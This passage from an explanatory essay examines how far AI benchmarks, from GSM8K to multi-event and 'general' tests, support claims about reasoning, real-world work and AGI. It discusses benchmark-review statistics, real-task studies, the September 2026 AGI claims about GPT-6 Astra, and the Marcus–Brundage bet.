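The GSM8K team knew about arithmetic mistakes and gave their own model a calculator, but other teams might not do the same. Bean and colleagues would prefer the marking program to accept an expression such as 12 + 12/2 and calculate the result itself. They would also measure how much each problem depends on reading, ask the same question in different words, and keep some problems secret.

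They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. The score is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general. If a multi-event benchmark listed GSM8K under "reasoning" and a newspaper then reported that a machine now reasons better than 95 percent of people, the score would support that claim even less.

The organisers could check part of this with correlations. If two events both measure memory, systems that do well in one should tend to do well in the other, and the two sets of scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores in a reasoning event. Psychologists call these two properties convergent and discriminant validity. If the memory events had a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.3 with the reasoning event, that would be good evidence that they measure something the reasoning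 event doesn't. If all three correlations were 0.8, the events might be measuring little more than how large and well trained each model is.

The second outcome is quite likely for language models, because a single factor explained so much of the variance in the equal-practice study by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt. When nearly every score rises together, organisers will struggle to show from the scores alone that their attention event measures attention.

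### The review of 445 benchmarks

GSM8K is better than most benchmarks in this respect. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 or 2020 up to 2024, for ones about language model benchmarks. A language model removed clearly off-topic papers. Then 29 experts read the remaining 522, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same questions about each.

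About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. So only about four benchmarks in ten had a definition that experts widely agree on. The rest had none, or measured something like "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways.

The tasks were often unlike anything people do outside a test. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query for someone who has asked a question in plain English. More than a quarter relied at least partly on readily available data, which can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, examiners choose easy numbers for a mathematics exam without calculators, so a model's score on it won't show how well the model handles awkward ones.

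Only 16 percent of the papers gave any estimate of uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare models, and 32 percent compared the results with a human baseline. About half argued that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

These percentages are rough. Two experts read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted ones. Even so, if an organiser assembles 20 existing tests to save money, most of them will probably have at least one of these weaknesses.

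### "General" benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes the stricter criticism that no collection of tests can measure general ability, however well each test is designed. Its title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a character from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

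Raji and colleagues look at GLUE and at ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. GLUE's makers asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and filtered them partly on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. The resulting tests didn't properly cover negation or implied meaning. ImageNet took its categories from a dictionary-like database that other researchers had built for a different purpose. About 45 percent of its pictures came from the United States and around 1 percent each from China and India.

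Even so, people treated both as measures of general progress. When one of Microsoft's models passed the human score on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

Averages across such tests can also be meaningless, because they treat a point on one test as worth the same as a point on another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80 percent accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but you would want at least 99 percent from a program that tells you which mushrooms are safe to eat.

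Raji and colleagues deliberately set AGI aside and discuss narrower claims, such as claims about general vision or language understanding. If their argument is right, it applies even more strongly to a benchmark for all of intelligence. They don't think adding tests would help, because a larger set would still leave things out. They would use benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and study general ability in other ways, for example by analysing a system's errors or removing one of its parts to see what changes.

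Later work has answered one complaint. Raji and colleagues say that a serious test of general ability would choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues did this using research on human abilities, though the I-athlon's list is closer to GLUE's. The DeepMind researchers hypothesize that their ten faculties capture what a general system needs, which can be tested. If a system beat most people on all ten and still couldn't do ordinary office jobs, the list would be missing something.

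A finite test seems able to support a general conclusion if its tasks are chosen at random. Pollsters can draw conclusions about millions of people by questioning a thousand chosen this way. To apply the same method to Nilsson's goal, organisers could write a long list of the tasks people do for pay and draw 300 at random. A system that could do only 99 percent of the tasks on the list would complete all 300 with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if a system completed all 300, the organisers could be fairly confident that it can do at least 99 percent of the whole list.

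Nobody has chosen 20 events this way, and it's not clear what it would mean to draw abilities at random. Without a random sample, it takes judgement to conclude that an AI that passed every event can do nearly everything. The list of paid tasks would also leave out bringing up children, making friends and everything else people do without pay.

### From test scores to real work

Even among people, tests predict how well someone will work only moderately well. In a 2022 re-analysis of many studies, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation between general mental ability tests and job performance at about 0.3. At that correlation, an employer who always picks the higher scorer of two applicants gets the better worker about 60 percent of the time.

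Machines can fail at work for reasons that would rarely matter for people. Researchers at Oxford tested this in 2025 with medical advice. When they gave GPT-4o and two other language models full descriptions of ten medical cases, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. Nearly 1,300 members of the public then imagined they had the symptoms, and some asked the models for help. Those who did named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than those who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Some users left out important symptoms, and others overlooked the right answer when a model gave it. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures.

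METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real programming tasks and checked the results automatically and by hand. The code passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to add to the project without further work. The sample is small and the model is old, but a multi-event benchmark would depend on the same kind of automatic marking.

Tests that use paid work directly should do better, but their results depend heavily on the work chosen, as two tests from the autumn of 2025 show. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compared documents and other products made by AI with those of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. They rated the best model's work as at least as good in just under half of the comparisons. In the Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, AI agents attempted 240 complete freelance projects, such as making an animated video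 or designing a building. The best agent finished 2.5 percent of them to a standard a client would accept.

Newer models tended to do better than older ones on both tests, so a higher benchmark total probably helps predict which model will be more useful, but it is a poor guide to how much work that model can do. Careful studies from the same season could be cited to support the claim that AI was close to matching professionals or the claim that it could do almost none of their work. Current models would score higher on both tests, but they probably still do better on well-specified tasks than on whole projects.

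Burnell and colleagues accept this limit and say their cognitive tests can't replace a trial of the system in the job it will do. They also want to measure a system's habits, such as how willing it is to take risks. An employer might reject a brilliant accountant who gambles with clients' money, and no test of ability would reveal the problem.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

In 2011 Goertzel and Wigmore thought it would be fairly easy to recognise human-level AI once it existed, and Goertzel (2014) still considered tests of partial progress the more controversial kind. The reaction to GPT-6 Astra suggests that judging whether an AI has reached human level is controversial too.

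OpenAI presented Astra on 3 September. Brockman said that people might later see this as the time when AGI was created, and that he thought "we're there". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived (Diario TI, *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*; Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Fox Business). He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units. Brockman shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (BusinessToday, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

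Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, and neither named a test that Astra had passed. R&D World reports that Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in the spring that AGI existed, so by the definition he used then, it couldn't have arrived in September. He meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

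On 10 September, the AGI Society, which is connected with the AGI research conferences, published a comparison of Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The list includes the Turing test, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, and the Robot Student Test, in which a machine has to get through university like any other student. The Society found no generally accepted test for AGI.

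The Society also found that nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the proposed abilities. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which checks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, it could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's existing results were uneven. It had nearly full marks on the hardest FrontierMath problems, but scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

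Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A different, unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to put it into a form that a computer could check. The Society also pointed out that people who credited Astra with the whole achievement were combining the results of two systems, a mistake that matters for any multi-event benchmark.

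Much of the excitement was about Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize itself said that this wasn't proof of AGI, and Diario TI explains that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Four more models had similar scores by November, so anyone who takes such a score as proof would have to accept at least five AGIs. The best models were still failing some of the very easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

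### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, who had helped organise the search for successors to the Turing test a decade earlier, was among the first to object. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built explicit models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, an approach he had advocated for years. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. After Huang's post, he complained of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in BusinessToday) and estimated that Astra met one or two of ten criteria he had published with Miles Brundage.

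Brundage is a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI and is much more optimistic about AI's progress. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on a bet about whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these tasks by that date:

- follow a new film, answer questions about its characters and summarise it without spoilers
- answer similar questions about a new novel
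- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
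- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn any mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

A panel of judges will decide. If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above about 91 percent (20,000/22,000).

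This test has a clear pass mark, which Huang's and Brockman's claims lacked, but the mark is much higher than human level in the usual sense. Passing requires eight of the ten tasks. Three of the ten call for prize-winning work with little or no human help, so nobody can pass without doing at least one of those. Most people could do perhaps four of the ten. The list combines criteria from two earlier essays by Marcus, which covered both AGI and intelligence on a par with leading humans. None of the tasks requires a body. Passing would be extraordinary, but a system that fails might still match an ordinary adult at most things.

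Marcus's count of one or two is an estimate by one side of the bet. He may have been thinking of the last task, since Astra helped to check the Navier–Stokes proof, but that doesn't show it could handle any proof. Someone would have to test Astra on new films, novels and games, and have the judges assess its performance, to get a result.

The terms of the bet also don't specify whether one system has to do all the tasks. The question is whether "there exist AI systems" that can do eight, so perhaps one program could write the legal briefs while another played the games. Marcus seems to have had the stricter version in mind at least once, because *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. If the judges accept a combination of systems, Brundage could win even if no one has built a general one.
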